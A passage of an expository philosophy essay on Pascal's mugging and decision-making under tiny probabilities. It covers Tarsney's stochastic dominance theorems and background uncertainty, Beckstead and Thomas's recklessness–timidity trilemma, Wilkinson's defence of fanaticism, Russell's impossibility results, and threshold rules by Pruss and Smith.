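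Pomatto and colleagues prove that background uncertainty never makes the $12 gamble dominant if it follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), however wide. The density of a bell curve falls by a larger and larger proportion per unit towards the edges, so far enough below the middle, a slightly better total is many times more probable than a slightly worse one. There the possible loss from the gamble outweighs the possible gain, and an agent who cared only about avoiding an extremely bad total could reasonably refuse it. Tarsney's results therefore apply to backgrounds with what he calls large tails, where the density never falls by more than some fixed proportion per unit. The Laplace distribution only just meets this condition. The background can still be close to a bell curve. In the $12 example, it is a normal distribution with 99 per cent probability and has heavier tails only in the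 remaining 1 per cent.

### The two theorems

Tarsney proves one theorem that guarantees dominance and another that sets a limit on it. Both compare the simple payoffs of two options, A and B, at each level x:

Δ(x) = Pr(A ≥ x) − Pr(B ≥ x).

A is more likely than B to reach x where Δ is positive, and less likely where Δ is negative. The area under Δ⁺, the positive part of Δ, is A's upside, and the area under Δ⁻, the size of the negative part, is its downside. A's advantage in expected value is the upside minus the downside. The probability density of the background is β.

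By the Sufficiency Theorem, A stochastically dominates B if

∫ Δ⁺(x) dx ÷ ∫ Δ⁻(x) dx > rate(A, B, β).

Here rate(A, B, β) is the largest ratio between the values of β at two points no further apart than the best and worst simple payoffs. In the gamble with two lives or one death, the upside is 1, the downside is ½, and the best and worst payoffs are three lives apart. The gamble therefore dominates if the density changes by a factor of less than 2 over any distance up to three lives, which is the condition found above.

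The proof starts with the difference that A makes to the chance of reaching any given total. This difference is the sum of the values of Δ, each weighted by the density of the background at a corresponding point. Any two of those densities differ by at most the factor in the theorem. If the upside exceeds the downside by more than that factor, the upside is still larger after weighting, so A improves the chance of reaching every total.

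As the background spreads out, its density changes more slowly and the factor approaches 1, so with enough background uncertainty any option with a higher expected value becomes dominant. Tarsney measures the spread by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the distribution. If this range is ten times the gap between the best and worst payoffs, the factor is about 1.15 for a Laplace distribution and 1.22 for a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails. An option whose upside is a quarter larger than its downside is sure to be dominant in both cases.

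By the Necessity Theorem, A can dominate B only if

max Δ(x) > max ∫ Δ⁻(x − y) β(y) dy,

where each side takes its largest value over all x. The left side is the most that A adds to the chance of reaching any particular simple payoff. The right side is the most that A's downside takes away from the chance of reaching any particular total. If A's whole advantage is a probability p of a prize, the left side is never more than p, whether the prize is a thousand lives or a googolplex. The right side does not depend on the prize at all. There is therefore some value of p below which A cannot dominate, however large the prize becomes.

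Tarsney shows the effect of this with two versions of the earlier gamble. Both have a 50 per cent chance of causing one death. With probability p, one saves two lives and the other saves 2,000. Otherwise nothing happens. The table gives the value of p above which the gamble is better than doing nothing. In each background distribution, the value has a 95 per cent chance of lying within 500 lives of the middle.

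| Prize | By expected value | By dominance, Laplace background | By dominance, Cauchy background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 lives | 0.25 | 0.25226 | 0.25969 |
| 2,000 lives | 0.00025 | 0.0030047 | 0.009452 |

For the small prize, dominance is almost as strict as expected value, and an agent that refuses the gamble at a probability of 0.253 is making a mistake on either standard. For the large prize, expected value requires the gamble from a probability of 0.00025, but dominance requires it only from 0.003, which is twelve times as high. Between those two probabilities, dominance lets the agent accept or refuse. The Cauchy background leaves the agent more freedom than the Laplace background, even though its tails are heavier, because more of its probability is close to the middle. Its interquartile range is about 79 lives, compared with 231 for the Laplace.

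The agent has this freedom because 2,000 lives is a lot compared with the background uncertainty. If the interquartile range were a billion lives, the threshold for the second gamble would fall almost to 0.00025. The theory allows more freedom than expected value when the prize is large compared with the background uncertainty, but its requirements for smaller prizes are nearly as strict.

### The threshold for the charity agent

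A rough formula for the threshold follows from comparing the two options at the middle of the background distribution. Suppose that the agent can either save s lives for certain or take a probability p of an enormous prize. Half of the probability lies within the interquartile range (IQR), so the average density there is 0.5/IQR. The sure thing makes the difference between missing and reaching the middle total if the background falls short by no more than s, which has a probability of about s × 0.5/IQR. The long shot makes the difference if the prize arrives and the background falls short by any amount, which has a probability of p × 0.5. The long shot does better only if

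p > s / IQR.

Tarsney gets the same approximation from the Necessity Theorem and estimates that it is accurate to within about a factor of two for most ordinary distributions. For Laplace and Cauchy backgrounds, the probability at which the long shot becomes dominant is about 1.4 times the approximate value. Once the prize is much larger than the interquartile range, its size makes almost no difference.

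The charity agent can either refuse to pay and save one life for certain, or pay and remove a 10⁻¹⁰ chance that 10¹⁵ people will die. Paying would prevent a loss instead of bringing a gain, but the calculation is the same. The table also covers the stranger's demand to cut off the clinic, where 1,000 lives are at stake for certain.

| Interquartile range of the background | Threshold when one life is at stake for certain | Demand for money | Threshold when 1,000 lives are at stake for certain | Demand to cut off the clinic |
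|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ lives | 10⁻⁹ | May refuse | 10⁻⁶ | May refuse |
| 10¹¹ lives | 10⁻¹¹ | Must pay | 10⁻⁸ | May refuse |
| 10¹⁴ lives | 10⁻¹⁴ | Must pay | 10⁻¹¹ | Must comply |

With a range of 10⁹ lives, the agent may keep the money, and the stranger can't change that by threatening more people. Tarsney points out that the agent's credence only has to end up below the threshold, whereas Baumann's reply required it to fall as fast as the stakes rise. To force the agent to pay, the stranger would have to raise the agent's credence to a little over 10⁻⁹, which takes evidence about 14 times more likely if the threat were real than if it were not.

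If the background uncertainty has a range of 10¹¹ lives, the agent must pay, because paying gives a better chance of reaching every possible total. The stranger threatened 10¹⁵ people, but with a Laplace background, a threat to about 11 billion would have been enough. Expected value favours paying once the threat reaches 10 billion. At a range of 10¹⁰, the formula gives 10⁻¹⁰, which equals the agent's credence, so whether the agent must pay depends on the exact shape of the background.

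The requirement to pay follows from the minimum requirement that nearly everyone accepts, assuming the agent cares about the total value in the world. It therefore holds even for an agent that rejects the dominance theory. An agent whose measure of value levels off towards some limit (one of the earlier replies to the mugger) also has to pay if the limit applies to the world's total, because a dominated option has a lower expected utility on *every* strictly increasing measure of value. If the background is that uncertain, an agent that rounds 10⁻¹⁰ down to zero and keeps the money also chooses a dominated option, so the first defence violates the principle on which the second rests.

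The theory also gives answers about games where expected value fails. Adding a dollar to every outcome of the Pasadena game should make it better. Neither version has an expected value, but dominance still requires an agent to prefer the improved one. In the St Petersburg game, the agent must be willing to pay at least a certain price, which depends on the background uncertainty, and may refuse to play above some higher price. If the prizes are lives instead of dollars and the background is a Laplace distribution with an interquartile range of 10⁹, the agent must be willing to give up about 30 lives to play. With a range of 10¹¹, the figure is about 36.

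### How uncertain is the rest of the world?

The verdict on the charity agent therefore depends on a quantity nobody can measure. Tarsney argues that anyone who cares about the total value in the universe should have a background with large tails and an interquartile range of at least 10⁹ lives, "and perhaps very much larger".

Tarsney gives three reasons for expecting large tails. Without them, an agent would have to become more and more confident about distinctions for which it has no evidence. For example, it might have to think the universe vastly more likely to contain 18,946,867,974,834 units of net suffering than one unit more. Cosmology also sets no upper limit on the size of the universe. Under one prior that cosmologists have proposed, the probability density of a volume V is proportional to V^(−5/3), so multiplying the volume by eight divides the density by only 32. Observation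 does little to change the far end of this distribution, because very large universes look alike from the inside. If larger universes are not systematically emptier, and average welfare might be positive or negative, uncertainty about total welfare has heavy tails in both directions.

The last reason is the simplest and needs the fewest assumptions. An agent that is unsure which distribution is right should mix the candidates in proportion to its credence in each. Far from the middle, nearly all of the mixture's probability comes from the candidate with the heaviest tails, so even a small credence in a heavy-tailed distribution makes the mixture heavy-tailed.

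The universe may be infinite, in which case its total value may be infinite or undefined. Tarsney acknowledges having no general solution, but shows that stochastic dominance handles this problem better than expected value does. Suppose an agent choosing between two options thinks there is a 45 per cent chance that the world is infinitely good, a 45 per cent chance that it is infinitely bad, and a 10 per cent chance that its value is finite and depends on the choice. Neither option has an expected value. But if both give the same chances of the infinite outcomes, the option that is better in the finite case stochastically dominates the other.

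To show that the background uncertainty is wide, Tarsney starts with life on Earth. About 10¹¹ humans have lived, along with probably more than 10¹⁸ mammals and more than 10²¹ vertebrates, and it is hard to say whether their lives were good or bad on average. Nobody knows how many other planets have inhabitants, or what those inhabitants' lives are like. Other people's future choices add to the uncertainty. If n of these choices resemble the agent's own and are independent of it, the spread of their combined result grows with the square root of n, so a million choices add 1,000 times the spread of one.

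Tarsney's arguments are good reasons to think that the background is very uncertain, but they make 10⁹ look far too low. The more uncertain the background is, the fewer demands the agent may refuse. Suppose the agent counts only the 10¹¹ humans and thinks the average life was equally likely to have been worth half a unit or minus half a unit. The interquartile range is then 10¹¹, and the agent must pay the stranger. If the agent also counts 10²¹ vertebrates at a millionth of the weight of a human, with the same uncertainty about their welfare, the range is 10¹⁵ and the threshold for giving up one life is 10⁻¹⁵. That is about the size of Monton's threshold, which was too low to protect the agent, and it would also oblige the agent to cut off the clinic.

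Agents that care about less of the world have more freedom. Tarsney considers someone who cares only about her own village. Her uncertainty about its future is still likely to be large compared with the stakes of most everyday choices, but far smaller than 10¹¹ lives. Someone who cares about the whole universe and also about keeping promises or being a good friend gains much less freedom. These concerns are part of the simple payoff, and the background is still much larger unless she counts a promise as worth something like a billion lives.

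### Objections

Anyone who thinks that paying the mugger is a mistake will find the theory too weak even when the background is narrow. With a range of 10⁹, the theory permits the charity agent to refuse the stranger, but it also permits the agent to pay, and to cut off the clinic. Tarsney accepts this. He thinks the intuition about such cases is that nobody *has* to take the long shot, not that taking it is irrational, and Smith holds a similar view about ignoring small chances. This is a reasonable account of what rationality demands of a person, but it does not predict what a particular agent will do. Whoever wants the agent to refuse must give it a further rule for choosing among the permitted options.

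A finite penalty for killing works better here than under expected value, where the stranger could outweigh it with a larger promise. Suppose the agent counts a killing as 1,000 times as bad as failing to save a life. The sure loss from cutting off the clinic then rises from 1,000 lives to the equivalent of a million. When the range is 10⁹, this raises the threshold from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, and no promise, however large, can offset that increase.

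When there is little background uncertainty, the theory allows choices that seem plainly wrong. If nothing else of value were uncertain, it would let an agent choose a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,001 people over saving 1,000 for certain. Tarsney replies that no real agent is in that position, and that standard expected utility theory allows the same choice. The reply is convincing for someone who cares about everybody. It is weaker for a person making the biggest decisions of her own life, such as whether to have a dangerous operation, because the stakes may be as large as all her other uncertainty about how her life will go. The theory then lets her be as reckless or as timid as she likes. Some people will think it should, if the decision affects only her.

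With a wide background, by contrast, dominance can sometimes require reckless choices, as Kosonen observes. In Tarsney's example, an agent can either save 100 lives for certain or reduce the probability of an existential catastrophe by 10⁻⁹. Averting the catastrophe might make 10⁵² future lives possible. If the interquartile range of the agent's background uncertainty is well above 10¹¹, it probably has to choose the second option. If it could reduce the probability by only 10⁻³⁰, the expected gain would still be 10²² lives, but it would be permitted to save the 100 people unless its background were vastly wider. The probability threshold is also proportional to the sacrifice, so a stranger can get a small sum from the agent at a credence too low for a large one, and can try asking for a large sum in small pieces.

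Tarsney does not think such requirements count against the theory, because the argument for avoiding dominated options is much stronger than anyone's intuition about a one-in-a-billion chance. If a long shot turns out to be dominant, the case for it is better than we thought. This is a good answer to someone who accepts the dominance requirement and cares about total value, since that person cannot consistently refuse the long shot. But it gives up part of what the theory seemed to offer. The original aim was to separate ordinary risks from cases like Pascal's mugging, and if background uncertainty is as wide as Tarsney's own evidence suggests, the theory groups the charity agent's case with ordinary risks.

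The theorems also assume that the background is independent of both the agent's choice and the outcome of that choice. This may fail in the charity agent's case. Suppose the threat could be real only if the universe held 2 × 10¹⁵ more happy people than the agent otherwise expects. If the threat is real and the agent refuses, 10¹⁵ of them die, which still leaves 10¹⁵ more than the agent expected. Paying therefore does not help the agent reach an ordinary total, whereas refusing saves a life and makes every ordinary total slightly more likely. With a range of 10¹¹, the agent may now refuse.

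A less exotic example is an agent that isn't sure whether insects can suffer. This makes it uncertain about both the value of a grant to protect insects and the total value in the world, so it can't treat the two as independent.

The theory can accommodate this to some extent. The agent can count whatever is correlated with its options as part of their simple payoffs and treat only the remainder as background. The theorem of Pomatto and colleagues still applies, and a wide enough remainder makes the option with the higher expected value dominant again. But because the simple payoffs now include the correlated part, the remainder has to be wider. In the example with the extra happy people, its interquartile range would have to exceed about 10¹⁴ lives, instead of about 10¹⁰, before the agent had to pay. To know whether it may refuse, the agent must therefore estimate both how uncertain it is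 about the rest of the universe and how much of that uncertainty is independent of the stranger's claim.

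## The case for giving tiny chances their full weight

A threshold rule protects the charity agent only if somebody can justify the threshold. The dominance theory lets the agent refuse only if it is not too uncertain about the rest of the world. The remaining position gives every chance its full weight and accepts the results, so it needs neither condition. Few of its defenders like the results, but they think every way of avoiding them is worse.

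### The devil's tickets

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person, with no afterlife, to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten happy years with probability 0.999 and nothing otherwise. The offer looks generous, so the person accepts. The devil then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and cuts its probability by 0.1 per cent.

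| Trades accepted | Happy years on the ticket | Probability that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 105 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 0.90 |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 0.50 |
| 13,808 | 10¹³⁸⁰⁸ | 1.0006 in a million |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

The devil talks fast and gets through 50,000 trades in an hour. The person dies that night, as anyone could have predicted.

Every trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, so someone who maximises expected value takes all of them and would take 50,000 more. Each trade looks hard to refuse, but taking them all means giving up a certain year of life for almost certain death.

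### Why every theory has to give something up

Beckstead and Thomas use the story to prove that any theory for ranking prospects must have at least one of three unwelcome features:

- **Recklessness:** for any sure prize and any probability above zero, some larger finite prize at that probability is better than the sure one.
- **Timidity:** however strictly one defines a "slight" fall in probability, there is some prize, and some slight fall in its probability, for which no increase in the prize would give a better prospect.
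- **Non-transitivity:** some A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

If a theory is not timid, then on some definition of "slight", a large enough increase in the prize always makes up for a slight fall in its probability. We can start with any sure prize and any target probability, such as one in a googol, and repeatedly lower the probability slightly and raise the prize until the new prospect is better than the one before. If each step lowers the probability by 0.1 per cent of its current value, reaching one in a googol takes about 230,000 steps. If the theory is also transitive, the final prospect, a tiny chance of a huge prize, is better than the sure prize. This holds for any starting prize and any target probability, so the theory is reckless.

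We can choose the falls so that they pass any given level, such as one in a million, instead of getting smaller and smaller without passing it. Probabilities just above and just below that level both count as close to it, so one step can reach it and the next can go past it.

The proof doesn't use expected value, so replacing expected value with another rule doesn't avoid the problem. Threshold rules and theories that put a limit on value are timid. The dominance theory is also timid if the ticket's outcome is the only uncertainty, because neither of two successive tickets then dominates the other. A theory counts as timid even if it simply doesn't rank the riskier ticket as better.

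Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, deny that "better than" is transitive. Beckstead and Thomas do not pursue that possibility. An obvious objection to it is that someone who thinks each ticket better than the one before, and the first ticket better than the last, would pay the devil to get the first ticket back and then start trading again.

### The trade that a threshold refuses

With a threshold of 10⁻⁶, the person accepts the first 13,808 trades, after which the ticket has a 1.0006 in a million chance of working. The 13,809th trade would lower this to 0.9996 in a million, which counts as zero, so the person refuses, and would still refuse if the devil offered a googolplex of years. With Monton's threshold of one in two quadrillion, the person refuses the 35,215th trade.

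It is strange to refuse this trade after accepting thousands on the same terms. The rule also applies far too late to help the dying person, whose chance of surviving the night is by then about one in a million. To stop while the ticket was still more likely than not to work, the person would need a threshold of about one half, which nobody would apply to ordinary risks.

A defender might say that when the prize is already enormous, even a slight fall in its probability is a serious loss. Beckstead and Thomas answer with a case in which the loss is small. In a raffle, there is a 10 per cent chance that someone draws a golden ticket, which starts a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An improved machine saves 10,000 lives but has a 1 per cent chance of failing, in which case it saves 999. The next model has the same chance of failing, and saves 100,000 lives if it works and 998 if it fails. After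 1,000 improvements, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives if it works and none if it fails. Each improvement loses one life in an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand, and gains at least 9,000 lives in an outcome 99 times as likely. If every improvement makes things better, then all 1,000 together do too, so a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives is better than a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000.

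A threshold of 10⁻⁶ causes no trouble at these probabilities, but it does if the chance of drawing the golden ticket is 1.0006 in a million and the machine fails once in a thousand times. An agent that follows the rule then rejects even the first improvement, preferring a machine that always saves 1,000 people to one that saves 10,000 almost every time and 999 otherwise. This is more serious than the objection that a particular threshold is odd, because it applies wherever the threshold is set.

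### Wilkinson's defence

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues for recklessness under the name "fanaticism". The paper begins with a donor who has $2,000. One charity would certainly use it to prevent one death from malaria. The other would research how to run minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, the research might let happy lives continue for ever. The probability that the donation makes this difference could be one in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson's intuition favours the malaria charity, but he concludes that the research is the better choice.

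He argues in part that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one in 100 chance of being a false match as on evidence with a one in a million chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. If people treat even 1 per cent as zero, their inclination to treat 10⁻¹⁰ as zero is weak evidence that they should. This is a fair point, but it does not count against someone who has worked out the expected deaths correctly and still thinks that the agent should refuse.

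He also replies to Smith and Monton that if every rule must allow some tolerance, and we may therefore ignore chances below some small level, the rule that allows this must have a tolerance too. We could then ignore chances below twice that level, then three times, and eventually all chances. Smith could insist that the tolerance doesn't grow in this way, just as a carpenter who may be a millimetre out doesn't get a second millimetre. But then at least one rule has an exact limit, which the argument from tolerance was meant to rule out.

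Wilkinson replies to Monton's point that we live only once by arguing that how well the world goes depends on countless decisions by many agents, so taking long shots may benefit the group even if it doesn't benefit any one person. This reply works only if the long shots are independent. In the positronium case, every donor is betting on the same fact about the structure of the universe, so if one bet fails, they all fail.

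Another of his arguments concerns scale. If saving one life for certain is better than a 90 per cent chance of saving two, then saving 1,000 should be better than a 90 per cent chance of saving 2,000. Now suppose that some sure good is at least as good as a chance of 10⁻¹⁰ of any prize. There are two possibilities for smaller sure goods:

- If the long shot is better than some smaller sure good, the ranking depends on scale. Multiplying the smaller good and the prize by the same large number makes the sure good at least as good again. Theories that limit value have this feature.
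- If the long shot is not better than any sure good, however small, then somewhere between 10⁻¹⁰ and 1 there are two almost equal probabilities such that no prize at the lower one is better than even a trivial prize at the higher one. Threshold rules have this feature.

In practice, nobody can estimate a probability accurately enough to know which side of a nearby threshold it is on. If an agent's threshold is 10⁻⁶, this is a problem when its best estimate is "about one in a million", but not when its credence is 10⁻¹⁰.

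### Distant galaxies and ancient Egypt

Beckstead and Thomas also argue that timid agents let irrelevant facts affect their choices. Suppose an agent with a threshold of 10⁻⁶ can create happy lives here. A distant galaxy, which the agent cannot influence, may contain a million happy people. Whether it does depends on an unknown fact that also affects the agent's own results.

| Number of happy lives | Probability 0.9995 in a million | Probability 0.001 in a million | Otherwise |
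|---|---|---|---|
| In the distant galaxy, whatever the agent does | 1 million | 0 | 0 |
| Added here by option B | 0 | 1 million | 0 |
| Added here by option C | 10¹⁵ | 0 | 0 |
| Total with B | 1 million | 1 million | 0 |
| Total with C | 10¹⁵ + 1 million | 0 | 0 |

Option C adds a billion times as many lives as B and is about 1,000 times as likely to add any. But an agent that applies the threshold to the total chooses B, because B's probability of a good outcome is 1.0005 in a million, which is above the threshold, while C's is 0.9995 in a million, which is below it. If the galaxy were certainly empty, both options would be below the threshold and the agent would no longer have this reason to choose B.

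Wilkinson's version uses ancient Egypt instead of the galaxy. In its severe form, the objection applies to theories that limit value. If the Egyptians were so happy that the world is already close to the limit, helping people today adds almost nothing. Threshold rules and the dominance theory avoid this problem, because adding the same known amount of past happiness to every outcome doesn't change how they rank options.

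Uncertainty about the past is harder to deal with. Take a theory on which a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of saving any number of people is no better than saving one person for certain. If the agent's uncertainty about past welfare follows a Cauchy distribution with an interquartile range of 2 × 10¹⁰ lives, the long shot stochastically dominates the sure thing when it could save enough people, as it did when the charity agent had to pay. So what the agent should do now depends on how uncertain it is about past welfare.

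Wilkinson thinks the next step is more damaging. Archaeologists know less about the ancient Indus Valley civilisation than about Egypt. Suppose the relevant uncertainty is about the Indus Valley and years of research would resolve it. Whatever the research found, the agent would then conclude that the long shot is no better than the sure thing. Yet until it does the research, it has to rank the long shot higher, even though it knows the research would change its mind. He calls this "deeply irrational". An agent that always ignores chances of 10⁻¹⁰ can avoid the inconsistency, but only by choosing a dominated option.

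Tarsney replies that background uncertainty may properly matter to a choice. In the Methuselah case, the years that the magic box adds or removes are years of his own life, so he has reason to consider them even though he cannot control them. Tarsney (2023) makes a related point about voting and existential risk in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, arguing that we should ultimately care about how well things turn out rather than about the difference we make. An agent that cares about the total value in the world also cares about the Egyptians, so it has no reason to leave them out of its calculations.

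This is a good answer to the complaint that Egypt has nothing to do with the agent's choice. It answers the Indus Valley case less completely, but the dominance theory makes that case milder than Wilkinson suggests. After the research, the agent would learn that it had been free to take either option, so it would never have to regret taking the long shot. It is still odd that the charity agent may have to pay the stranger today, when it could refuse if it knew exactly how much value the rest of the universe contained.

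### Russell's results

Russell finds neither argument persuasive, because in their general form the principles behind them lead to contradictions. The distant galaxy argument relies on *separability*, the principle that if one prospect is better than another, it is still better when we add the same unaffected prospect far away to both. The proof that separability leads to a contradiction uses the St Petersburg game with happy lives as prizes.

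Someone flips a coin until it lands heads, which takes n flips. Lottery W creates 2ⁿ happy lives. Lotteries X and Y also depend on one extra coin:

| | Extra coin lands heads | Extra coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| W | 2ⁿ | 2ⁿ |
| X | 1 | 2 × 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Y | 2 × 2ⁿ − 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 2 × 2ⁿ | 2 × 2ⁿ |

Gamble X has a 1/2 chance of creating one life, a 1/4 chance of three, a 1/8 chance of seven and so on. Gamble W has the same chances of two, four, eight and so on, so it stochastically dominates X. It also dominates Y, a gamble with the same probabilities as X. By separability, W in both galaxies is better than X in one and W in the other, which is better than X in one and Y in the other. But X and Y together create exactly as many lives as two copies of W, however the coins land, so two copies of W would have to be better than themselves, which is impossible.

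The contradiction disappears if separability applies only to prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, and this weaker principle is still enough to prove recklessness. Russell doubts that we should trust it, since the only obvious reason to believe it (that distant things we cannot affect don't matter) supports the unrestricted principle equally well. A defender could reply that infinite cases often break rules that are sound elsewhere. In the Pasadena game, for example, the total depends on the order in which the payoffs are added, even though order makes no difference to finite sums. That makes the restriction less arbitrary, though it doesn't prove the weaker principle.

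### A gamble better than all of its prizes

Recklessness causes a similar problem by itself. Beckstead and Thomas start from any prize. Recklessness implies that there is a second prize such that a 1/2 chance of it is better than the first for certain, a third such that a 1/4 chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on without end, with the chance halving each time. A gamble that offers all of these chances at once is at least as good as any one of them alone. Since each chance is better than the previous prize for certain, the gamble is better than every prize it can give.

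Someone who won such a gamble would give up the winnings, however large, to play again. This violates the principle that one prospect can't be better than another if every possible outcome of the first is worse than the second, and the violation doesn't depend on assuming expected value. The better-designed threshold rules and theories that limit value avoid this problem.

The same gamble undermines the Indus Valley argument, which relies on *negative reflection*, the principle that if A would not be better than B whatever the answer to some question, A is not better than B now. Suppose there are two independent gambles of the kind just described, and each prize in the second is slightly larger than the matching prize in the first. The second gamble stochastically dominates the first, so it is better. But once we learn what the second gamble paid, whatever it is, the first gamble is better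 than that finite prize. Negative reflection therefore implies that the second gamble is *not* better. Anyone who accepts both stochastic dominance and negative reflection has to reject recklessness, so Wilkinson cannot use the two principles to argue for it.

The table sets out Russell's main results. *Compensation* means that enough good in one place can make up for a loss in another, and *background independence* is separability for a distant outcome that is certain. The *sure-thing principle* is that if two options are equally good unless some event happens, whichever is better if it happens is better overall.

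| Assumed together with stochastic dominance | What follows |
|---|---|
| Separability for finite prospects, compensation | Recklessness |
| Separability for all prospects, compensation | Contradiction |
| Negative reflection | Recklessness is false |
| Negative reflection, background independence, compensation for gains and losses | Recklessness, and so a contradiction |
| Sure-thing principle, background independence, compensation for gains and losses, and the ability to compare an even gamble on a good or a bad outcome with the status quo | Recklessness about gains, about losses or about both |

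The last row is the best argument for recklessness from these results, because its premises don't contradict one another. It also shows what someone must reject to use each defence against the mugger. Threshold rules violate the sure-thing principle, because they treat two options as equally good when they differ only in a very unlikely case, even though one is better in that case. On the dominance theory, some even gambles can't be compared with the status quo. Theories that limit value violate either compensation or background independence. Russell thinks all the consistent options are strange and that it is too early to be confident in any of them.

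### Any chance of infinite value

The stranger in Pascal's mugging names finite numbers, which avoids the old objections to Pascal's argument about heaven. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless agent has to face that argument again. Such an agent would give up any certain finite good for a tiny chance of some larger finite good. An infinite good is better still, so the agent would also give up the certain good for the same chance of an infinite one. On slightly stronger assumptions, it always prefers a higher chance of infinite value to a lower one, however much finite good it loses. A stranger who wanted the charity's money could therefore promise infinitely many lives instead of a large finite number.

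Infinite value is hard to dismiss as impossible, because cosmologists cannot rule out an infinite universe. It is also hard to argue that our choices have no effect at all on the chance of achieving it. One response is that we can best pursue infinite value by helping humanity survive and flourish, because a flourishing civilisation would be most likely to find it. This might leave most of our decisions unchanged, but it would change the reasons for them. For example, the main reason not to smoke would be to live long enough for somebody to discover how to give you infinite value, and avoiding lung cancer would be a minor benefit.

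The response also stops working once people have a real alternative. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants at the limits of technology who are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible. They could build an excellent finite world, but if they are reckless they will probably spend almost everything on looking for a way to achieve infinite value. Each failure makes them more certain that they will not succeed, but they carry on because they are never completely certain.

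An agent that doubts recklessness may still be reckless. Suppose it divides its credence among several moral theories, each of which ranks gambles by the expectation of its own measure of value. The agent ranks gambles the same way by its own measure, and it prefers whatever all the theories agree is better. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that the agent's measure must be a weighted sum of the theories' measures, with a positive weight for each. If one of those measures has no upper limit, neither does the sum, so a credence of one in a million in a single reckless theory would make the agent reckless. Beckstead and Thomas note that this could equally be a reason to reject this way of handling moral uncertainty, and the agent could instead follow the theory it thinks most likely to be true.

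### Between paying and refusing

Tarsney shows that the opposite requirement, that agents always prefer sure goods to tiny changes in probability, also fails. Suppose that an agent would always rather save one more person for certain than shift a probability of one in a million from a worse outcome to a better one. There are a million equally likely states of the world, and the agent starts with an option that saves 1,000,001 people in all of them. It would accept a change that saved one more person in every state and then 1,000,001 fewer in the first state. It would accept the same change for the second state, and so on through all million. Each change is an improvement by the agent's own standard, but together they leave it saving exactly 1,000,000 people in every state, one fewer than at the start.

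Tarsney concludes that people who dislike recklessness should allow agents to have no preference either way about long shots, as the dominance theory does, rather than require agents to refuse them. The proof supports this conclusion well because its assumptions are very weak. It requires only that preferences are not circular, that a sure better outcome is preferable to a sure worse one, and that any outcome could be improved.

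The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has suggested that people may set formal decision theory aside in extreme cases. Russell's results give this some appeal, because they show that every formal theory has some strange consequence, and we do not usually trust a method in conditions where it is known to fail. But the devil's trades become extreme gradually, so someone who sets the theory aside still has to stop at some ticket, and the trilemma applies to informal judgements about which ticket is better as much as to formal ones. The person could hold that, at least at one point, the riskier of two neighbouring tickets is neither better nor worse than the safer one, however large its prize. This is a milder form of timidity, because the person does not have to say that the safer ticket is better. It is close to Tarsney's view, but without a theory of where the gaps in the ranking are.

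## What the threshold is applied to: outcomes, states or tails

Anyone who ignores chances below a threshold has to say what they are chances of. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss 2022) shows why with a lottery. Someone picks a whole number at random from −1 to two million, and the player receives that many dollars, or pays one dollar if the number is −1. The player wins about a million dollars on average and has about one chance in two million of losing a dollar, so the game is plainly worth playing. But each number has a probability of about one in two million, so an agent with a threshold of one in a million ignores every possible outcome and has no basis for choosing to play.

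The agent could ignore unlikely results only until their total probability reaches the threshold, but Pruss objects that this doesn't settle which results to ignore. An agent that starts with the worst ones will never insure against a rare enough disaster, and one that starts with the best will never buy a ticket at long enough odds. His own rule splits the threshold between the two ends. The agent finds the lowest value that it has no more than half the threshold's probability of exceeding, and counts any better result as only that good. It treats the worst results in the same way. In this lottery it counts the top prize of $2,000,000 as $1,999,999 and the loss of a dollar as zero, so the game keeps almost all its value.

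### Grouping outcomes

The problem also arises outside lotteries. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Martin Smith (2022; not the Nicholas Smith who defended thresholds in 2014) imagines drilling into a wall to hang a painting. One in 10,000 similar houses has asbestos in its walls, half of them blue asbestos and half brown. With a threshold of one in 15,000, someone who lists the two kinds separately ignores both, because each has a probability of one in 20,000. Someone who lists "asbestos dust" as a single outcome has to count it. Requiring the most detailed description doesn't help, because the drill could release millions of slightly different mixtures of plaster, wood and concrete dust, each with a probability below the threshold, so the rule would give no answer.

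One repair is to keep the threshold from exceeding the probability of the most likely outcome, so that at least one outcome always counts. This fits Nicholas Smith's view that the threshold can differ between decisions. In Pruss's lottery all the numbers are equally likely, so they all count and the game gets its full value. But if we add one ticket that pays nothing, zero becomes twice as likely as any other result. An agent that lowers its threshold only as far as it must will then count zero and ignore everything else, so it will value a game that pays about a million dollars on average at nothing. A threshold set as a fraction of some other outcome's probability may instead exclude nothing. Martin Smith points out that if one divides the outcomes finely enough, they all become about equally unlikely, none falls below the threshold, and the rule reduces to expected value.

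Kosonen considers grouping outcomes by value, so that two outcomes count as different only if the agent prefers one to the other. Blue and brown asbestos are equally harmful, so they form one outcome and the person has to take it into account. This doesn't help with Pruss's lottery, where every prize has a different value.

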